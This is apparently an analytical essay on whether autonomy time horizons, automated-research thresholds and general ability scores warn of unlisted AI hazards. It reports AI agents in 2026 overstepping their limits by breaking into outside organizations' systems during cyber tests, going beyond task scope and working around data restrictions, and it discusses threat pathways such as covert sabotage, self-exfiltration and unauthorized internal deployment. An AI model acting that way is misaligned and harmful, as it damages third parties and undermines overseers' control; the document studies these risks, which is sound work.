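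METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in various ways, and the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR can therefore be more confident about how fast autonomy is growing than about a given model's level, which a developer needs to know to apply a fixed threshold.

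Changing the tasks can have a larger effect on the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change would shorten the warning time from 8.3 months to 6.8. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

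The formula also assumes that each doubling is about as hard for AI as the one before. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian tested a similar assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so a model could go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Difficulty rose more steadily outside that range, which mildly supports using the assumption in a calculation that starts at 8 hours. But few tasks are long enough to show whether the pattern holds up to 40 hours.

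The last row of the table matters most in practice, because developers release models in steps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was 2.4 times as long. With the same improvement, the successor to a model just short of the 8-hour line would start at about 19 hours, and the developer would lose more than half its warning. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate every model. It also publishes horizons only for public models, while developers use stronger ones internally.

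Eight months might be enough to run more thorough tests, but it is probably too short for the slowest protections, such as securing a model against theft by a state-backed group. Much of that time had already passed by November 2026, since a model at 27 hours is only about two months from 40 hours at this pace.

### Which harms need a long task

The necessity argument for autonomy is strongest where an AI system would have to cause the harm by itself over days or weeks. A model that usually fails at an hour's work will almost certainly fail at long solo projects, such as surviving on the internet while people try to shut it down.

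METR's definition of a task partly answers Shevlane and colleagues' point that people can supply the abilities a model lacks. METR's long tasks are coherent pieces of work that no one can trivially split into independent parts, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. Someone who helped a model through such a task would need to understand the work well enough to carry the results from one session to the next. A low time horizon is therefore some reassurance about what an unskilled person could do with a model, but much less about what a skilled person could.

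The same definition counts a large job as short if it is made up of short, separate tasks. METR, for example, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This is sensible for measuring difficulty, but a harm that consists of a thousand short actions would also count as short, whether one agent performed them all or several agents split them.

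Some harms need only one short action. Within minutes, a model could submit a false report to an authority, delete records or give dangerous advice. Most such acts would be far from catastrophic, so a defender of the necessity argument could set them aside. But the damage an action does depends on what the model can access as well as how long it works. An agent that controls an important system might do serious damage with one command, and measuring its time horizon would not distinguish it from the same model in an empty test environment.

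There is no particular reason to expect unlisted hazards to resemble the escape scenarios that ARC Evals tested for in 2023. Unless they do, long projects that a model carries out without skilled help would not account for most of them.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment

Developers already use missing abilities as evidence of safety. METR (2025), reviewing a pilot report by Anthropic, inferred that risk was low partly from the model's limited capabilities. The following March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but this time partly because people had used the model for weeks without major incidents.

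Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a more elaborate argument. It covers the company's models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to pursue a harmful aim unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledged that it might be underestimating these abilities and that they might change suddenly as models grow.

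This is a version of the necessity argument in which the required abilities are stealth and autonomy. Anthropic applied it to eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might deliberately do poor safety research, undermine particular safety projects, plant flaws in code for later models to use, or corrupt the data that later models learn from. It might copy itself out of the company and operate alone, or keep running inside the company without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. Anthropic claimed that its "threat modeling is sufficient", so that low risk along these pathways would mean low overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment. It did not claim to have covered every danger from AI. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, points out that the company's three main threat models are not an exhaustive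 list.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the eight pathways useful and even necessary, but argues that ruling them out is not sufficient because it does not rule out everything else. Anthropic wrote the list and then considered how to deal with each item, so its success with those eight is weak evidence that it can handle pathways not on the list. He compares this to testing a system on examples its designers have already seen. Anthropic's success would be stronger evidence if the eight had been a "held out test set" that it had not prepared for.

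He also objects that Anthropic's threat model covers only deliberate harm and excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He thinks most of the harm in the events leading up to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a side effect of whatever the models were trying to do.

Anthropic could reply to the point about a ninth pathway that if its models can't act covertly, they should also fail at many plans outside the list, including any catastrophe they would have to prepare in secret. Mowshowitz partly accepts this. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now, and that a strong and general version of it would help in many areas but still not give him high confidence. The reply is much weaker against his objection about mistakes, since a model that causes harm by accident doesn't need to hide anything. The sufficiency claim therefore seems plausible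 for deliberate, secret sabotage but unsupported for other kinds of harm.

METR gave its own judgment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact parts but made no redactions.

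METR's reliance on limited capabilities is awkward, because it had struggled to establish how limited they were. In June, before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR still had reason to doubt that Mythos 5 could reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread detailed instructions, prioritized poorly on an open-ended problem, and seemed to be roughly on the existing trend. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's own tests had also run into trouble. By February, most of the company's autonomy evaluations were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic relied mainly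 on a survey of 16 staff instead.

The conclusion of low risk may well be right, but it now depends on extrapolation and expert judgment, which are less secure than a test the model clearly fails. Each new model whose capabilities METR cannot bound makes the necessity argument harder to use, even for the harms it suits best.

### Whether autonomy measures predicted the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed cases of AI agents acting on real computer systems without permission. None was a catastrophe, but each is a rough test of whether measuring autonomy would have given warning of trouble.

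The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and they broke in while working through a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's framework had no autonomy threshold at the time, so no autonomy result could have obliged the company to act. The more relevant warning came from cybersecurity, a named category that OpenAI was already tracking. The test existed because people knew that models were becoming good at breaking into systems.

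Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from one supplier, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left it connected to the open internet. After finding these cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

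In the UK institute's case, by contrast, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. They asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases from a wider range of evaluations and from the company's own use of Claude. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much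 less severe than the earlier break-ins.

An 8-hour threshold would have applied to some of this, since METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by late February and Mythos Preview at 16 or more by May. It would have come too late for the earliest known case, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, because the longest horizon METR had published by then was about five hours. Anthropic did not discover that case until August. In the meantime, METR had counted the absence of major incidents in public use as evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe. The January case happened in a test, so it does not directly contradict that evidence, but it shows that a record can look clean partly because incidents have not been found yet.

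Even an early time-horizon measurement would have been of limited use. The necessity argument is correct that the models needed some autonomy to break into a system. But a long time horizon also makes a model useful for ordinary programming, and millions of other runs by equally capable models caused no such incident. The failure here was that the models went outside the limits of their task, and a time horizon only measures whether a model finishes a task.

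Anthropic did have more specific warnings. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins and the UK case to a failure of operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both behaviors in the documents it publishes with its models. The important warnings are easier to pick out afterwards, and those documents also describe many behaviors that led to nothing. Still, unlike a number of hours, these findings would have suggested what to guard against.

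Anthropic once explained the incidents differently. In a letter to the US Congress, it called them "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but it later walked back that account (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The four break-ins would not have happened as they did without the configuration error, but the error cannot explain the UK case, where the internet access was intentional.

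Anthropic's response to the cybersecurity incidents is also hard to reconcile with the claim that its list of eight pathways was sufficient. It cited the incidents as a reason for raising its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although, as Mowshowitz observes, the pathways do not deal directly with cyberattacks. Anthropic could fairly answer that the pathways describe catastrophes and that these incidents were small, but evidence from outside the list was still enough to change its assessment.

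## Automated AI research as a warning sign

Developers track autonomy because an AI system might need it to cause harm, but they track automated AI research mainly because it could speed up everything else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that automated AI research alone could accelerate progress until all the threats in its table "(and more) develop very quickly".

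This is the acceleration argument, in which a broad ability makes hazards arrive faster than people can list them. Only the words "and more" extend the category to unlisted hazards. Without them, it would be an early warning of chemical weapons, biological weapons and misaligned AI, which already have their own rows in the table. Anthropic gives no examples of what the words cover. They must at least include cyberattacks, which have no row, but those are a familiar danger that the company chose to leave out. The words most naturally also cover dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic offers no evidence for this, though it would be odd if faster progress sped up only the dangers on one company's list.

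Anthropic also has the category because it worries that fast progress in energy, robotics, weapons or AI could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. This could happen without any of the other threats in the table. Anthropic leaves this harm partly undefined, since it does not specify who would gain power or what they would do with it.

### The thresholds

All three companies set thresholds for automated AI research, but the thresholds measure different things. The table gives OpenAI's levels from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and Google's levels as worded in September 2025.

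| Developer and level | What would meet it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
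| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a cost comparable to that of human researchers |

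Anthropic's acceleration level also requires the new rate to be double what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

OpenAI's High level measures how much a model helps researchers. The substitution and automation levels measure what a model can do in place of people, and the acceleration levels measure how fast models improve. The speed of improvement matters most for unlisted hazards. A company could hand much of its research to AI and progress no faster, for example because it lacked the chips to run more experiments. In that case, we would have no particular reason to expect new hazards sooner.

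### Doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic illustrates its threshold with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power to train its models and also finds methods that are three times as efficient. The combined effect is like having nine times the computing power, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one:

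9 × 9 = 81

The doubled rate is therefore 81-fold a year, not 18-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, better methods would have to supply the remaining 27-fold improvement (81 / 3), which is three normal years of progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3).

Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, there is an estimate of how much more productive the researchers would have to be. Cotra was commenting on a study of Anthropic by her colleagues at METR, in which she took no part. Her calculation has three steps:

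1. AI help with research does not by itself make the supply of computing power grow faster. For overall progress to double, progress in methods must therefore more than double. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two are about equally important, so that progress is proportional to √(labor × experiment computing). If experiment computing stays on its old path, labor must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
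3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. In the past, hiring and growth in computing power made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to sustain the faster pace. After several months, Cotra thinks the necessary labor speed-up may be about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if each researcher had ten working days for every actual day. Giving each researcher nine new colleagues would usually achieve less, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported speed-ups of about 12 times, close to her figure, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

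The calculation also works in reverse. With Anthropic's example as the baseline, computing power supplies half of normal progress and methods supply the other half. Leaving out Cotra's third step, the results are:

| Labor speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
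| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Doubling every researcher's productivity would therefore speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labor and experiments are equally important. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 in the model instead of 0.5, labor would have to be about 5 times faster to triple the rate of progress in methods. With an exponent of 0.3, it would have to be about 39 times faster. Nobody knows the right exponent well enough to infer the pace of progress from how productive researchers feel.

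### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study ran for eleven weeks, ending on October 29, and took the equivalent of about 2.5 people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyze the data.

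METR had far more access than outside evaluators usually get. It saw Anthropic's benchmark scores for internal models and the company's forecasts for a future one. But it depended on data Anthropic supplied, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main public evidence is an internal capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of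 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on how METR analyzed the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. More of the acceleration would be real under the second explanation, but there isn't enough public data to tell which is right.

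METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by the autumn, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the overall rate doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level, which would narrowly fail a requirement that AI double the rate by itself. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling.

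Readers cannot check most of this reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means evidence for this warning sign will often be too sensitive to publish. METR added that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, so even the full record might not have settled the matter.

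### The 1.97 figure

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had written about automated research in its August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

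METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". This seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, yet the public wording made it sound as though Anthropic was safely below its threshold.

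In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading METR's broader assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

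### Anthropic's determination of November 10

Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had filed the registration statement that US law requires, known as an S-1. It revised the passage on automated research twice in about two weeks. Zinner compares the versions:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
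- On November 2, it added that it had failed to identify such an acceleration in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it stated that it had determined that the threshold was met.

The third version is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company wrote that it made the determination "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also reported that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

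The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet its threshold through the pace of progress across several models, even if no single model can do a researcher's whole job. The policy also covers what Anthropic "expects", so the company does not have to wait until it observes the doubling in its data.

A warning based on expectations comes earlier, but outsiders can hardly test it. Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The material it had redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of the determination, and promised further reports.

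### How late the warning comes

Benchmark scores become available only after researchers have developed and trained a model, so a faster trend in scores is evidence of research that has already happened. The delay grows if a company averages over a long period to smooth out noise. Suppose a company measures its progress over the preceding 12 months, and its rate of progress doubles overnight. After three months, the measured rate is only 1.25 times the old one, because nine of the 12 months still belong to the slower period. It is 1.5 times the old rate after six months and reaches double only after a year, during which the company has made two years of progress at the old rate.

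Comparing the trend before and after a suspected turning point, as METR did, is quicker but less certain, because only a few models may have come out since the turn. Even looking back over a full year, METR had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Outsiders wait even longer for signs of acceleration. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. The scores of internal models ruled out that reading. Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration had also been rising. The company estimated 1.5 times or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, and about 1.7 times in its documentation for a Haiku model.

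OpenAI's Critical level includes an early sign and a late sign. The late sign is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI's models would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the company could be sure it had crossed the line. The early sign, a superhuman research-scientist agent, avoids this delay. But Anthropic's experience suggests that AI could speed up research substantially before any such agent exists.

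Developers can reply that besides benchmark trends they also watch leading indicators, such as how much code AI writes and how much faster their staff think they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

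Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to estimate what this figure means for research output (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude checked the mathematics. Even if he is right, the table above shows that overall progress can speed up much less than researchers' output rises. An eightfold rise in code might mean a twofold rise in researchers' output, which would speed up progress by only a fifth.

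Asking staff directly has other problems. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools increased the value of their work by a median factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. They reported a median threefold increase in speed, which METR expected to overstate the change in value. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt the size of both figures. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff in its February risk report, but METR (2026) judged that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed it. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that its models could substantially accelerate research before they could fully automate it.

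In April, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the safety organization Redwood Research, discussed a report that Claude Mythos Preview had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Under the post's strict interpretation, such a claim means that the company would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having technical employees who got four hours' work done in every hour without any AI. The post called a speed-up of that size very unlikely at the time. Seven months later, Cotra was arguing for a speed-up of about ten times. The post may have been right about April, but the size of the gap suggests that there is little agreement on what these indicators measure.

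Forecasts are the other way to anticipate the data, and public forecasts have mostly been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who gave Cotra feedback on her post, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also thinks METR's findings surprised its own team. He was not surprised himself, and takes the widespread surprise as a sign that people had been discounting what the companies were telling them.

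Anthropic's use of expectations is still better than waiting for a confirmed trend. The company also writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements, though it had not done so as of version 3.4 of its policy. An earlier threshold would produce more false alarms, but false alarms are less burdensome when the requirements are mild.

### Changing the definition

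A threshold is of little use as a warning if the developer redefines it whenever a model comes close. Anthropic changed its definition of dramatic acceleration during 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, compared the company's rate of progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions. By version 3.4, in July, progress also had to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period that Anthropic had observed without such contributions. The April version required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but by July this had to seem likely.

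Both changes made the threshold harder to meet, and Anthropic made them not long before its private estimate came out just below two. Suppose the company's rate of progress is 1.9 times its earlier average, but progress during its fastest extended period without AI help was 20% above that average. Under the new comparison, which uses the fastest period, the acceleration is about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.2). The new comparison could therefore move a company from near the threshold to well below it without any change in its models.

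The new wording has a reasonable defense. Progress is uneven, and Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. Comparing the present rate with the fastest earlier period prevents an ordinary good year from meeting the threshold. The strongest point in Anthropic's favor is that it declared the threshold met in November even under the stricter definition. That counts against the suspicion that it tightened the wording to avoid meeting the threshold, though it does not show that Anthropic would have waited as long under the April wording.

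OpenAI's levels leave less room for this kind of change because they compare the present with a fixed year, 2024. But people's memories of how they worked in 2024 will become less reliable. Google's "historical rates" are the most open to interpretation, since the length of the period and the choice of measure could determine whether recent progress counts as substantially faster.

### What faster progress reveals about hazards

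Even a timely and accurate measurement would show only that hazards may come sooner. Suppose experts have typically described a new danger nine months before any model could cause it. If the pace of progress doubles and the experts work no faster, they will have about four and a half months' warning. That is useful to know, but it applies equally to every hazard, so it doesn't help them work out which hazards to look for.

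The measurement may not apply equally to every hazard. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. AI might therefore be improving twice as fast as before at mathematics and programming, but no faster at persuasion or business strategy. If an unlisted hazard depended mainly on those other abilities, the acceleration would be little help in predicting when it would arrive.

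Anthropic's share filing describes one danger that could follow directly from automated research. The company warned that it might lose sight of parts of its own work, to the point where people would find them hard to understand and control. This is more specific than "and more", and it gives the company something to monitor. But the acceleration argument was supposed to cover dangers no one has thought of as well.

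A separate problem is that Anthropic's definition requires automation to plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster progress. The cause makes little difference to the near-term hazards. If a developer doubled its rate of progress by buying far more chips, it would not meet the threshold, even though new abilities would arrive just as quickly and people would have just as little time to study them. The requirement does make sense for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating, because AI that improves AI research could speed up its own improvement in a way that a larger budget could not.

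The rate of progress also would not reveal what is wrong with an existing model. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold, but that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models remained low. The opposite case is more worrying, because a laboratory improving at its usual rate could still release a model with a severe hazard that nobody had noticed.

Developers can fairly answer that they have other categories for their current models, including cyberattacks, weapons and misalignment, but this answer works only for the hazards on their lists. For an unlisted hazard in a model people are already using, a developer would need evidence about the model itself rather than a measure of the pace of AI research.

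## General ability scores as a warning sign

A general ability score summarizes a model's results across many subjects. The correlation argument relies on such scores and holds that dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability. If the argument is right, a developer whose new model scores far above its last one has reason to suspect dangers it has not listed, even when tests for the listed dangers find none.

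### How many benchmarks become one score

Benchmarks wear out quickly. A test that separates models well one year may be too easy for all of them the next, so models released years apart have often taken few of the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) borrows a solution from educational testing, where statisticians use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI applies the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how it uses a large set of results to estimate the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form, the relationship is:

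expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models came out about 14 months apart, so ten points represented roughly seven months of progress.

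The steepness matters a great deal for warnings. Take two hypothetical benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150:

| Model's capability | Score on a gradual benchmark (a = 0.1) | Score on a steep benchmark (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 99% |

A dangerous ability that followed the steep curve could go from almost absent to working about half the time while the index rose by only ten points. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark's results, which lets it convert an index value back into an expected score on that benchmark. An ability that nobody has tested has no results to fit, so a developer might know exactly how capable its model is in general and still not know whether the unlisted ability starts at 140 or 180 on the index.

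The index also takes for granted that one general ability lies behind all the scores. Researchers can check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. That average is the first principal component. If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one), the share of the variation it explains is:

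share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%, so one number accounts for most of the differences between models. But using that number to predict a model's score on one of these benchmarks only reduces the typical error to √0.27, or 52%, of what it would otherwise be. If scores on the benchmark typically lie 20 points from the average, predictions from the general score will typically be off by about 10 points.

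### How closely abilities move together

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that the first component explained about three-quarters of the variation in language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks. They tested whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate, and found that many largely tracked general ability. Knowledge useful for making weapons also rose with general ability, which supports the correlation argument for a danger that people had already named. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning (a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs) to teach models to reason.

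Epoch AI reported similar results in 2025. Benchmarks in different subjects typically had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for benchmarks in the same subject. At 0.7, a model's score in one subject accounts for about half of the variation in another (0.7² = 0.49). Epoch also found a smaller pattern that it called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better on tasks that require acting with tools, and worse on mathematics and images, than their general ability implied. A warning system based on general ability could therefore underestimate how well a model acts with tools, which many harms would require.

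Even these correlations probably overstate what a score can reveal about an unlisted hazard. The comparisons mix models from different years, and almost every ability has improved over that time. Two abilities that improved for unrelated reasons would still correlate strongly across five years of models, though perhaps not at all among models released in the same month. In that case, the general score would give a developer little information beyond what the model's release date provides.

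### Mathematics and the attack on HAWK

The best recent example in the argument's favor comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is authentic, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

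HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if it could be found efficiently, but not whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The person working with Mythos knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

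In a separate project, Mythos made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and the attack remains completely impractical. The HAWK attack did not endanger anyone's data either. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as experimental, and no one had deployed it.

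The wider pattern fits the correlation argument. Language models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics over the preceding months, and Anthropic concluded that the same abilities had applications in cryptography. Anthropic says that models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier, so the change is roughly consistent with a rapid rise in ability.

None of the three companies' main lists had a category for breaking cryptography. OpenAI's and Google's cyberattack categories arguably covered it, since a broken signature scheme could help an attacker. But a mathematical flaw in an unused scheme would not meet OpenAI's thresholds, which describe working attacks on real systems. HAWK is therefore an example of a hazard that the lists left out or mentioned only indirectly. Because people have long known that mathematics can be used to break codes, the case can't show how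 well a general score would work for a danger that nobody has conceived.

Google's framework gives general ability scores a formal role. In the September 2025 version, Google carries out a further risk assessment when a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it uses general tests, including tests of reasoning, to help decide when that has happened. Assessors then work through scenarios in the domains Google has already identified. After a jump in mathematical reasoning, they would have gone back to their cyber scenarios and examined ciphers only if one of those scenarios included them.

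According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, Anthropic used its own version of the index in its safety-policy evaluations of Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack. The model was a visible jump in ability. Its successes in mathematics and its earlier discovery of bugs in cryptographic software were both reasons to look at ciphers in particular, but a single general score gives no such reason.

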